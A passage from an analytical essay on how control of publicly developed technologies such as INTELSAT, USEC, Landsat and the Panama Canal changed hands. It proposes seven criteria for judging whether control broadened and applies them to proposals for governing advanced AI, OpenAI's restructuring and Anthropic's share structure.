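| USEC, 1998 | The US President, then shareholders | Congress and its auditors, then investors and a committee that relied on USEC's figures | The President, then investors and a government that could replace USEC as buyer of Russian uranium | Utilities at contract prices, before and after | Nearly $1.9 billion to the Treasury, which kept the clean-up bill |

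INTELSAT's member states lost the most voice, since they kept only an assembly that supervises a company it does not control. The US government also lost some voice when it sold USEC, because it could no longer order the company to accept lower profits on Russian uranium. Small commercial networks had complained to Congress about the NSF's contractor, but they had no similar forum once private carriers ran the backbone.

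Exit grew most on the backbone, where new carriers eventually undercut the old ones and many households got a choice of access company. INTELSAT's customers on busy routes could leave too, but most of them already could before the sale. Buyers of Landsat images under EOSAT gained neither voice nor exit, because they had no say over the price and no American rival to turn to.

Only the canal's handover put an entire new public in control. The ICANN transfer and the end of the nuclear monopoly gave narrower powers to groups that had lacked them, such as governments other than that of the United States and people living near a reactor.

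Ownership does not predict these results. When nuclear power moved into private hands, outsiders gained a right to a hearing they had lacked under the public monopoly. Landsat's users were worse off even though the government never sold a satellite. Testing whether control has broadened therefore requires checking who holds particular powers after the first owner has gone.

### Seven criteria

Each of these criteria comes from a contrast between two cases.

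1. More independent parties can appoint, remove or block the people in charge. Before 2016 the Commerce Department alone could replace ICANN, and five separate groups now share the power to remove its board. Intelsat went the other way, from more than 140 member states to four investment funds in under four years.
2. Affected people who own nothing can bring a complaint that binds. Environmental groups owned no part of the Calvert Cliffs plant, but they forced a federal agency to rewrite its rules. The families on the Indio river have had more than 200 meetings with the canal authority, which still decides whether to build the reservoir. A complaint can bind without succeeding, as long as those in charge have to answer it and obey the result.
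3. The supervisor's money and information do not depend on the organization it supervises. The NSF's Inspector General had a public budget and could obtain the agency's records. ITSO has to negotiate its budget with the satellite company. Money alone is not enough, though. The committee that oversaw USEC did not need the company's money, but officials could not properly check USEC's claim for $200 million without USEC's own figures.
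4. Duties survive resale and bankruptcy. Intelsat's public service obligations have outlasted five changes of ownership and a bankruptcy, probably because the FCC attached them to the company's licences. USEC's promise to keep both its plants open lost its force within two years, when the company's credit rating fell.
5. Rivals can enter and users can leave. New carriers could build backbones to compete with the old ones, and the price of carrying data fell enormously. Nobody can build a second .com, and Verisign raised its price four times by the maximum allowed.
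6. The proceeds reach those who bore the cost. Panama had accepted the original canal on terms that American coercion made much worse, and its treasury now receives the profit. (American taxpayers, who paid for the construction, receive none of it, so people can disagree about who bore the cost.) Taxpayers got a good price for USEC's shares, but they kept the old plants' liabilities and were soon paying to rescue the Russian uranium agreement.
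7. The transfer can be undone. Congress could take back Landsat because the government still owned the satellites. INTELSAT's members gave up nearly everything, and American law bars the former signatories from regaining control.

### How many parties hold the power

Counting the parties in control is harder than it sounds, because a member with 22 per cent of the votes is not the equal of one with half a per cent. Political scientists have the same problem with parliaments. Their usual solution is the effective number of parties, a formula that Laakso and Taagepera published in 1979. For a company or a treaty body, the same formula gives the effective number of holders:

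effective number = 1 ÷ (the sum of each holder's squared share of the votes)

Squaring gives large holders more weight. If ten holders have 10 per cent each, the squares add up to 0.1 and the effective number is 10. If one holder has everything, the effective number is 1. Caulier and Dumont (2005) explain in *The effective number of relevant parties* that scholars usually read this number as a count of imaginary parties of equal size.

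In 1999 the United States had about 22 per cent of the votes on INTELSAT's Board of Governors. If the other 142 members had split the remaining 78 per cent evenly, each would have had about 0.55 per cent. The squares of all the shares would then add up to 0.0527, with 0.0484 from the United States and 0.0043 from the other members combined. One divided by that total is about 19. Any less even split would give a lower number, and some members used the satellites far more than others, so 19 is the highest possible value.

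The FCC's *Order authorizing transfer of control from Intelsat Ltd to Zeus Holdings Limited* (2004) describes the owners who took over in January 2005, four funds with 25 per cent each. The squares of their shares add up to 0.25, so the effective number of owners was 4.

The formula misleads when one holder has more than half the votes. In December 2007 the FCC approved Intelsat's transfer from the four funds to a company controlled by BC Partners (FCC 2007). BC Partners still had about 71.9 per cent of the votes according to a later order (FCC 2012). It could win any ordinary majority vote by itself, yet the effective number of holders was between 1.7 and 1.9, depending on how the other shareholders divided the remaining votes. *The Effective Number of Parties* (2009) makes the same criticism of the formula's use for parliaments.

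Caulier and Dumont propose replacing each party's share of the votes with its voting power, meaning how often its vote can turn a losing side into a winning one. Suppose three shareholders have 45, 45 and 10 per cent of the votes, and a decision needs more than half. Any two of them can pass it, so the smallest has as much power as each of the others. The effective number of shareholders is 2.4 when calculated from vote shares and 3 when calculated from voting power. When one shareholder has a majority, nobody else's vote can change the result, so the power-based number is exactly 1.

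For a handover, it is simpler to keep the original formula and add checks on who can decide alone and who can block a decision. These checks also account for special voting rules, which the formula ignores.

| Body | Effective number | Who can decide alone | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELSAT's Board, 1999 | At most 19 | Nobody | No single member, unless a decision needs more than 78% of the votes |
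| Intelsat under four funds, 2005 | 4 | Nobody | Any two funds |
| Intelsat under BC Partners, 2012 | 1.7 to 1.9 | BC Partners, in majority votes | BC Partners |
| Panama Canal Commission | 2 | The United States | The United States |
| ICANN's Empowered Community | 5 | Nobody | Any two groups |

Each of the four funds appointed one of Intelsat's four directors, and decisions needed the approval of three, so one fund could not block a decision alone unless the decision treated it differently from the others. INTELSAT's early years show why the two checks need separate answers. In 1964 the United States had more than 60 per cent of the votes, so it could block important decisions alone, but it needed some of its allies' votes to pass them.

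The parties also have to be independent of one another. The Panama Canal Commission had nine directors, which suggests an effective number of 9. But American law required the five American directors to vote together. If the four Panamanians did the same, there were only two holders, and the American side always won because it had five of the nine votes.

ITSO's Assembly gets the highest score, 149, because each of its 149 member states has one vote. ITSO (2025) lists them in five regions, from 14 states in Eastern Europe and Northern Asia to 45 in Africa. If every region voted as a bloc, the effective number would fall to 4.4. Both numbers measure only control of ITSO, which has no satellites, and sharing that control widely means little if ITSO has few powers.

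The formula must use shares of the votes, which can differ from shares of the stock. When SES applied to buy Intelsat, the FCC noted that three financial institutions owned by Luxembourg held 16.67 per cent of SES's equity but 33.33 per cent of its votes. If a decision required two thirds of all votes, Luxembourg could block it with the help of almost any other shareholder.

Outsiders can also have the power to block a decision. In 2004 the FCC waited for the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the Pentagon before it approved the sale to the four funds, and it made approval conditional on the company's network security commitments to those departments. SES accepted a similar agreement in 2025, according to the FCC. Privatization therefore took away most governments' votes over the satellites while giving the US government more power to block a sale. The 2004 sale was not very controversial,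 though, since nobody petitioned the FCC against it.

A right to block also has little value if nobody will use it. Many governments keep a "golden share" when they sell a company, which lets them veto a takeover or other major change. *From State to Market* (Megginson and Netter 2001), a survey of privatization research, reports that 90 per cent of British share offerings included one, but that governments almost never used them to influence a takeover. An Italian official explained that a veto publicly declares that the government disapproves of the buyer, which is awkward and could cause a diplomatic incident. ICANN did use its contractual right to stop the sale of the .org registry, but only after thousands of organizations had protested and California's attorney general had intervened.

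### What is necessary and what conflicts

A handover broadens control only if people outside the new owner can remove or block those in charge, or bring a complaint that binds them. Excellent, cheap service doesn't show that control has broadened, because some monopolies also served customers well. Whichever power outsiders have must also survive resale and bankruptcy, or it will last only until the first owner sells. If that power depends on a supervisor, the supervisor also needs independent funding and information.

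Customers who have a real choice of provider can rely on competition instead of a vote. A household that dislikes its internet provider would usually rather switch than attend the company's meetings. But competition cannot protect people who are not customers. Someone who lives next to a reactor is still exposed to its risks after switching to solar panels.

The ability to undo a transfer can partly make up for weak supervision. Congress did not need to supervise EOSAT forever, because it could give the next satellite to someone else. Money cannot make up for lost control in the same way. INTELSAT's members received a fair price for their shares, but the smallest of them could not have used its roughly $1.5 million to buy back a vote on satellite prices.

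Some of the criteria conflict. Giving more parties the power to block prevents one of them from taking over, but it can make bad leaders harder to remove. ICANN's board can survive a recall if two of the five groups fail to respond. INTELSAT's management complained about slow decisions for a similar reason.

Reversibility can lower the sale price. In the earlier example, investors who want a 12 per cent return would pay about $750 million for an income of $100 million a year for twenty years. If they also expect a 5 per cent chance each year that the government will take the company back without compensation, they would pay only about $540 million. The government can promise compensation to get a better price, but then it may struggle to afford the reversal. Panama recovered its ports and now faces claims of about $3.5 billion.

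Competition can also lower the sale price, since buyers will pay more for a monopoly. USEC was worth more to investors because it had exclusive control of the Russian uranium. When these aims conflict, it seems wiser to accept a lower price. A government can borrow or raise taxes to replace the money, but it may never get another chance to set the terms of control.

Exit can also weaken voice, as Hirschman feared. INTELSAT's equal-price rule lost its support in rich countries once their customers had other suppliers.

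Finally, wide ownership may conflict with good management. Estrin and Pelletier, in *Privatisation in developing countries*, report that companies generally improve more under a foreign firm or a small group of owners than after a public share sale. This is a reason not to measure accountability by the number of shareholders, since a few competent owners who answer to a strong regulator may be easier to hold to account than many shareholders who don't vote.

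### What the large studies of privatization measure

The seven cases are a small, non-random sample. The United States built or led the development of most of these technologies, and several of the handovers are well documented because people fought over them, so successful, uneventful transfers may be missing. A single case can still show that something is possible. The USEC case shows that a seller can accept a promise that the buyer is able to weaken, but not how often sellers make that mistake.

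Larger studies help with this problem. Megginson and Netter reviewed 38 studies of companies that governments had sold. Almost all the studies found that performance improved. The companies usually became more efficient and profitable and invested more. The Paris and New York stock exchanges, which benefit from share offerings, supported the survey, but it also reports results unfavourable to privatization.

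The gains could be large. A World Bank-sponsored study compared twelve companies, mostly airlines and regulated utilities, with estimates of how they would have done under state ownership. In eleven of the twelve cases society as a whole gained, by an average of 26 per cent of the company's sales before privatization. Another study followed 218 Mexican companies, whose output rose by 54 per cent while their workforce fell by half. By its estimate, 64 per cent of the improvement in profits came from higher productivity, 31 per cent from savings at the expense of laid-off workers and 5 per cent from higher prices.

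These are serious arguments for private ownership, but most of the studies measured company performance. Megginson and Netter warn that few checked whether companies did better only because they used their market power to charge more, and they found little evidence about the effect on consumers. When Britain broke up and privatized its state electricity generator, costs fell by a lasting 5 per cent a year compared with continued state ownership. Yet the producers and their shareholders took more than the whole gain, leaving consumers and the government worse off.

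Governments may also have sold their healthiest companies first, which would make privatization look better than it was. Megginson and Netter acknowledge this but point out that the study with the best controls for it still found that private companies did better.

The studies contain little about whether outsiders could question or remove the managers, but one result bears on the spread of control. In the largest share offerings, which began with at least 500,000 investors, the number of shareholders fell by a third within five years. A government that sells shares to the whole population should not expect ownership to stay that widely spread.

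Later reviews are more cautious. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Public to private* (2021) summarizes Radić, Ravasi and Munir's review of 316 papers. Banks and manufacturers, which already had competitors, tended to improve after a sale, while results for water and electricity companies were mixed. For those companies, effective regulation and opening the market mattered more than the sale.

Estrin and Pelletier reach a similar conclusion. A study of electricity in 36 developing and formerly communist countries found that competition improved performance more than privatization did, and that privatization helped only alongside an independent regulator. In Latin America, private investment often extended utility networks to more people, including the rural poor, but prices often rose too. In Bolivia, the privatization of water companies was associated with better access, but public anger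 at higher charges helped return the sector to public ownership in 2006.

Most of the seven handovers resemble an electricity grid more than a factory, because the equipment is expensive and customers have few alternatives. The mixed results for utilities are therefore a better guide to these handovers than the average for all companies. The utility results also support the criteria on competition and independent supervision, but they don't show whether the other criteria matter as much.

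### Whether technology explains the results

The handovers did not cause all the price changes that followed them. Optical fibre and better computers would have lowered the price of communications under almost any owner, and PanAmSat and the first ocean fibre cables arrived thirteen years before INTELSAT's sale. USEC's old plants would have been expensive for anyone to run.

A simple comparison of performance before and after a handover can miss the handover's effects, because they may begin before the transfer itself. Megginson and Netter describe a comparison of two Canadian railways, one state-owned and one private. The state railway caught up with its rival between 1992 and 1995, after the government had announced its sale but before the sale took place. The Panama Canal's management also began to improve before the handover. In both cases the prospect of the transfer may have caused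 the improvement.

This objection is much weaker when the outcome is a legal power. Cheaper cables may explain why INTELSAT's members cared less about voting on its prices, but the members themselves abolished the vote when they approved the new arrangement. Likewise, Congress gave neighbours the right to a reactor hearing in a particular law, which no improvement in reactor design could have done. The cases are therefore better evidence of who gained or lost powers than of who got cheaper service.

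Technology affects how much a power matters. A vote on satellite prices matters less to a country with three cables than to one with none. So the same handover can do one user little harm and leave another with no protection.

### The custodians that came before

The bodies that controlled these technologies before the handovers were often hardly accountable themselves. Courts could not hear lawsuits against INTELSAT. The NSF did not announce that it had allowed its contractor to sell commercial access, and the Atomic Energy Commission kept its experts' warning about Lagoona Beach from the public. A real company will fall short if it is compared with an ideal public body.

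This is a good reason to apply the criteria to the arrangements both before and after a handover. On the right to complain, Intelsat did better after privatization, because courts could then hear cases against it. Panama's citizens had far more power over the canal authority than over the American commission. A supporter of privatization could also argue that votes in INTELSAT gave less power than they appeared to, since they had not stopped the United States from authorizing competitors.

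But a bad custodian could usually be reformed without a handover. INTELSAT's members cut the American share of the votes by nearly two thirds without selling anything. Congress separated nuclear regulation from promotion by creating a new agency, and USGS made Landsat images free while the government still owned the satellites. Each reform met at least one criterion that a sale might have failed.

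Such reforms do not always work either. *Whatever Happened to Privatization?* (Nellis, 2021) reports that the World Bank first tried to improve state companies through better policies, finances and management, mostly without changing their owners, and that the results were modest. Those companies were in poorer countries, often with weaker institutions than the United States, so their record may understate how much a body like INTELSAT could have changed. Still, it suggests that defenders of public control should show how they would reform a failing custodian, and that supporters of a sale should likewise show who will hold the buyer to account.

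## Applying the criteria to the control of advanced AI

Every handover so far began with a government or a consortium in control. Private companies built frontier AI (the most capable AI systems of the day), so governments have no such systems to hand over yet. They could still create a joint AI project and later pass its technology to companies, as INTELSAT's members did with their satellites. Control can also move between private holders such as founders, investors and trustees, as it already has at OpenAI and Anthropic.

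The older cases offer only limited lessons for controlling advanced AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Differences often noted in these works are that AI develops faster, that software is harder to monitor than uranium, and that private industry leads in AI whereas states controlled nuclear technology from the start. Hatz still thinks such comparisons are worth making, partly because they can show that an old arrangement would fail for AI.

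Another difference is that a transfer of AI is harder to undo than any of the earlier ones. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training, and these fit in a file. A company that returns the file can secretly keep a copy, whereas a company that returns a satellite no longer has it.

### An INTELSAT for AGI

Forethought's 2025 report recommended INTELSAT as a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any job a person can. Forethought based its case on INTELSAT's early history and did not consider the later years in detail. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote that report, set out a concrete design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He expects many of the specifics to be wrong and offers them for criticism.

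The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would ban frontier training outside the project. MacAskill wants this monopoly so that the developers can slow down at a dangerous moment without a rival overtaking them. He wants several countries involved so that none ends up in sole control. A small group could also agree quickly, and the five English-speaking members already share secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a similar partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, also for security and legitimacy.

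The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, including non-members, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. MacAskill also describes the American share of the votes as 52 per cent. But votes are based on equity, and companies can buy equity without getting votes, so the American share of the votes could be larger than that.

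| Which equity carries votes | American share of the votes |
|---|---|
| All of it | 52% |
| All except the 23% for sale, because companies bought it | 67.5% |
| Only the founders' equity | 77.6% |

Major decisions, including deploying a model, releasing its weights and passing the project's intellectual property to private companies, need two thirds of the votes. In MacAskill's summary, two thirds of the founding members must also agree, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight. His draft treaty omits that second condition, so if companies bought nearly all the equity for sale, the United States could privatize the technology alone.

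It could also block any action against itself, because enforcing the treaty is a major decision and a country with more than a third of the votes can block those. A country that the members decided was not in good standing would lose its equity and its access to AI trade, and the draft provides no tribunal to hear an appeal. The draft also has no equivalent of INTELSAT's Assembly, where every state had one vote. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a seat on the board. If 190 countries shared the reserved equity, Chad would get roughly 0.04 per cent, well below that threshold.

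The allies' best protection is physical, because half of the data centres would be outside the United States and the leaders of all the founders would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, two thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. INTELSAT's members had no comparable protection when the United States authorized a rival against the wishes of almost all of them.

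MacAskill's proposed treaty would be temporary, like INTELSAT's first agreements. Its members would negotiate permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. The United States accepted a similar promise to renegotiate in the 1960s because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that a country whose lead in AI was growing might be less willing to give up influence. The first treaty should therefore set the terms of any later sale, while the United States still needs chips and equipment from its allies.

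| | In the draft treaty | What INTELSAT's later years suggest adding |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Two thirds of the votes can pass the technology to companies | Consent from two thirds of the founders, and a licence for a limited time instead of a sale |
| Supervision | No separate supervisor | A body with its own money, access to the data centres and the power to suspend the licence |
| Return | Nothing | Rights that revert after a serious breach, a bankruptcy or an unapproved change of control |

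A high voting threshold would not be enough, because INTELSAT's Assembly approved its own privatization unanimously. The members lost their power through the terms they accepted, which left them with a supervisor that came to depend on the privatized company for money and gave them no right to take the satellites back.

If the ban on outside training stayed in force after a sale, the buyer would have a legal monopoly on frontier AI. That would raise the sale price, as exclusive control of the Russian uranium did for USEC, and leave customers with no other supplier. Lifting the ban would let in competitors but might also spread dangerous capabilities. If the members still thought the ban necessary for safety, they would have a good reason not to sell.

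### What a share in AGI would decide

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, would rather build on existing companies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, and people, funds and governments all over the world buy their shares. He does not claim great confidence in the model but thinks it compares well with the realistic alternatives.

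One of his reasons is speed, since companies and stock markets already exist, whereas a treaty could take years. Another is security, since secrets would be hard to protect in a project with staff from nearly 200 countries. He also hopes that a government with a stake in the leading company would be less tempted to race against or sabotage it.

His legal argument is that American law protects property better than it protects treaty partners. In agreements of 1943 and 1944, the United States promised Britain full cooperation in atomic energy during and after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off anyway. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, but the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, even from foreigners.

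This is a good argument about money but a much weaker one about control, because compensation does not restore anyone's vote, as INTELSAT's smaller members found.

Shareholders in an American company normally elect directors and approve mergers and other major changes. The managers, under the board, would decide which AI products to build, whom to sell them to and at what price. Even the right to elect directors depends on the class of share. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share carries one vote and a Class C share, which might go to founders, carries 1,000. If a company issued 999 Class A shares and one Class C share, the holder of the Class C share would own 0.1 per cent of the company and could outvote everyone else combined.

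Bostrom calls these numbers merely illustrative and would ideally like votes to be widely spread. He answers the complaint that poor people can't buy shares by comparing share ownership with nationalization. On a scale where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he estimates that world stock ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92. A project belonging equally to all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. This is a fair point against nationalization, but the scores measure only ownership, and control could be far more unequal if one class of shares carries 1,000 votes per share.

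One commenter on the paper, who had turned down a chance to invest early in Anthropic, objected that the model would legitimize a huge windfall for founders and early investors. The reply in another comment was that governments could tax the largest gains more heavily.

The model comes closest to meeting the criterion on competition, provided there are several companies, which Bostrom doesn't specify. By design, it fails the criterion on undoing a transfer. Bostrom wants to make it as difficult and costly as possible for the American government to seize a company, because foreign investors would otherwise not trust their shares. The government could still forbid a product or halt development, but it would find it hard to replace the people in charge, and everyone outside the United States would depend on the American government to regulate well.

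### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has already provided a test of whether a board can remove the head of an AI company. It began as a non-profit, whose board controlled the business that grew up inside it. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors applied huge pressure (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

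OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and used it. But nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board would have had little to govern without them. Like the Wallenberg family in Sweden, the employees got their way because they could credibly threaten to leave.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 to raise money on more ordinary terms. When the deal closed, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 per cent of the business, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. Later fundraising may have diluted those stakes, but the foundation's right to appoint and remove the company's directors does not depend on how much stock it owns.

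This is the closest thing in AI so far to the sale of a public asset. The old structure capped investors' profits, and anything above the cap belonged to the non-profit. The non-profit gave up that claim in exchange for its shares in the company and a right to more if the company's value rises enough. Whether it got a fair price depends on how likely enormous profits were, which nobody knows.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could set conditions on OpenAI because a charity's assets were involved. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' returns. The attorneys general must also receive advance notice of major governance changes.

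These officials have public budgets and can investigate without OpenAI's help, so they are in a much better position than ITSO. They have the same limitation as the Californian attorney general who intervened in the sale of the .org registry, since they answer only to the voters of two American states. The foundation is a less independent check than it looks, because most of its directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed. Delaware required that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, serve only on its board.

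### Anthropic through all seven criteria

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for the offering, calls the company's structure "novel". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside investors' returns. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, chooses most of the board.

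| Who | What they can decide |
|---|---|
| The trust | Four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders, through a single share | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and so normally the other three directors |
| Employees | A few matters, including some disputes over one of the trust's directors |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of the votes on general matters |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost nothing, since most of their shares have no votes |

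*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who helped design the trust, says the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful, perhaps soon. The founders' share, which is newer, is meant to help insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

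The trust's majority is less secure than it appears. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, explains that a board committee can reject the trust's choice for one designated seat, or its attempt to remove that director without cause, and the employees then decide. The trust therefore chooses three directors freely, the founders choose three, and the employees may decide the seventh. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is a realistic possibility, since OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023.

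The seven criteria give a mixed result:

1. **Independent parties in control.** Before the listing, investors with preferred shares elected one director and common shareholders elected two, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Now the founders normally choose all three. The trust is an independent voice, but its trustees elect their own successors, so people outside it have little say over who they are.
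2. **Binding complaints by outsiders.** The directors must consider the people whom Anthropic affects, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how they strike that balance. Somebody who suffers a direct injury can use the ordinary courts. Nobody has a right to a hearing before Anthropic releases a model, as a reactor's neighbours have before it gets a licence.
3. **A supervisor with its own money and information.** The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out. In early October the trust's founding agreement was still not public, according to loops, so outsiders could not check what the company had to tell the trustees. The listing helps somewhat, because Anthropic must now publish regular accounts.
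4. **Duties that survive resale and bankruptcy.** The trust's share has no expiry date. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days, so the trust should eventually gain power. Bankruptcy is a different matter. Intelsat's wiped out the old shareholders, and a court could presumably cancel the trust's share too. Anthropic has about $131 billion in hand, by Mowshowitz's count, but has committed itself to roughly $800 billion of computing.
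5. **Rivals and exit.** Customers can switch to OpenAI, Google and others. Anthropic does well here, though competition also makes caution expensive. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and will not slow down unless the whole industry does.
6. **Proceeds to those who bore the cost.** Private investors supplied the capital and will receive most of the gains, which is fair as far as money goes. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stock, and Anthropic has put about 5 per cent of the company into a public benefit fund. People who would bear the cost of a serious accident have no claim on the profits.
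7. **A way to undo it.** No government ever owned Anthropic, so none can take it back as Congress took back Landsat. The trust can replace most of the board, subject to the dispute over the seventh seat. Public shareholders cannot remove the founders' share.

The founders' control will not shrink as they give their money away. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that they own about 240 million ordinary shares each, roughly a tenth of the company. After the promised donations they would own about 2 per cent and still have a majority of the general votes. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. Otherwise, according to the filing, those shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

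One reasonable defence of this is that the founders can say no if public shareholders want Anthropic to release a profitable model that its safety staff want to delay. Investors who dislike the terms do not have to buy the stock. Such terms have not been bad for investors elsewhere, either. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that since 1980, American technology companies with unequal share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class trailed slightly. But stock returns measure only how well founders served investors. Anthropic's structure protects its leaders from investors without making them answerable to many other people, so much depends on the judgement of the founders and four or five trustees.

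### Auditors whom the companies hire

Outside auditors could supply some of the missing supervision. Belfield suggests that independent assessors could examine the risks before a company trains a frontier model. Some of the works Hatz reviewed propose that private auditors check a company's governance and security under public oversight, while public bodies run the most safety-critical tests of models. How well this works depends largely on who chooses and pays the auditor, because a company that hires its own can avoid the strict ones.

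An audit can be sound even when the audited company pays for it. Companies on American stock exchanges have long paid their own auditors, but since the Enron scandal a public board has inspected those auditors and can bar them from the work. An AI auditor without such a board above it has a strong reason to please its client. ITSO shows how badly this conflict of interest can turn out, even when the supervisor is a treaty organization with 149 member states.

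It would be safer for the companies to pay into a common fund, and for a public body to assign the auditors and pay them from it. If that is too ambitious, appointing auditors for a fixed term of several years would at least stop a company from dismissing one over a single critical report. Either way, auditors need the right to inspect systems and records directly, so that they do not have to rely on the company's figures the way USEC's overseers did.

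Companies have good reason to worry about giving more people access to unreleased models, because anyone who can examine a model may leak it and the weights are an obvious target for spies. Auditors could work inside the company's buildings and take nothing away, much as government inspectors do at defence plants. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to have evaluators embedded in the company.

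An audit also needs consequences. Unless somebody can make a company fix the poor controls an auditor finds, the audit will provide information but no accountability in Bovens's sense. A regulator could have that power, as could a board that has promised in advance not to release a model after a failed audit.

### Open weights

Some companies publish the weights of their models, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify them. Supporters often call this democratizing AI. Seger and colleagues found four meanings for that phrase, and open weights clearly serve two of them, wider use and wider development. Open weights may also spread profits, since a small firm can build a product without paying the developer for every use.

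Governance is different because the developer alone usually decides whether to publish a model, what to train it on and whether there will be another. Seger and colleagues therefore warn against treating access as the whole of democratization. They think more people should be able to influence decisions about release, and the public might sometimes prefer to keep a model closed. Landsat's free images likewise let more people use the data without giving them control over the program.

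Still, open weights weaken the developer's control in one important way, because a hospital with its own copy of a model can keep using it if the developer raises prices, changes its rules or goes bankrupt. INTELSAT's poorer customers would have benefited from that security. Outside researchers can also study the model without asking permission, which makes the developer's claims about it easier to check.

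The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that it cannot be undone. If the model turns out to help people make biological weapons, the developer can withdraw its own service but not the copies, and users can remove many safeguards. Nuclear controls offer little guidance here. Hatz notes that some scholars who want to control AI chips as governments control uranium accept that published weights have no direct nuclear parallel. Chip controls can make it harder to train a new model, but they do much less to restrict one that people have already downloaded.

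Under MacAskill's design, releasing weights is a major decision, which several countries would have to approve if his condition about the founders were kept in the treaty. Outsiders could then have more control over a model that stays closed than they have over most open ones. The hospital would also have to wait for nine governments and might never get its copy.
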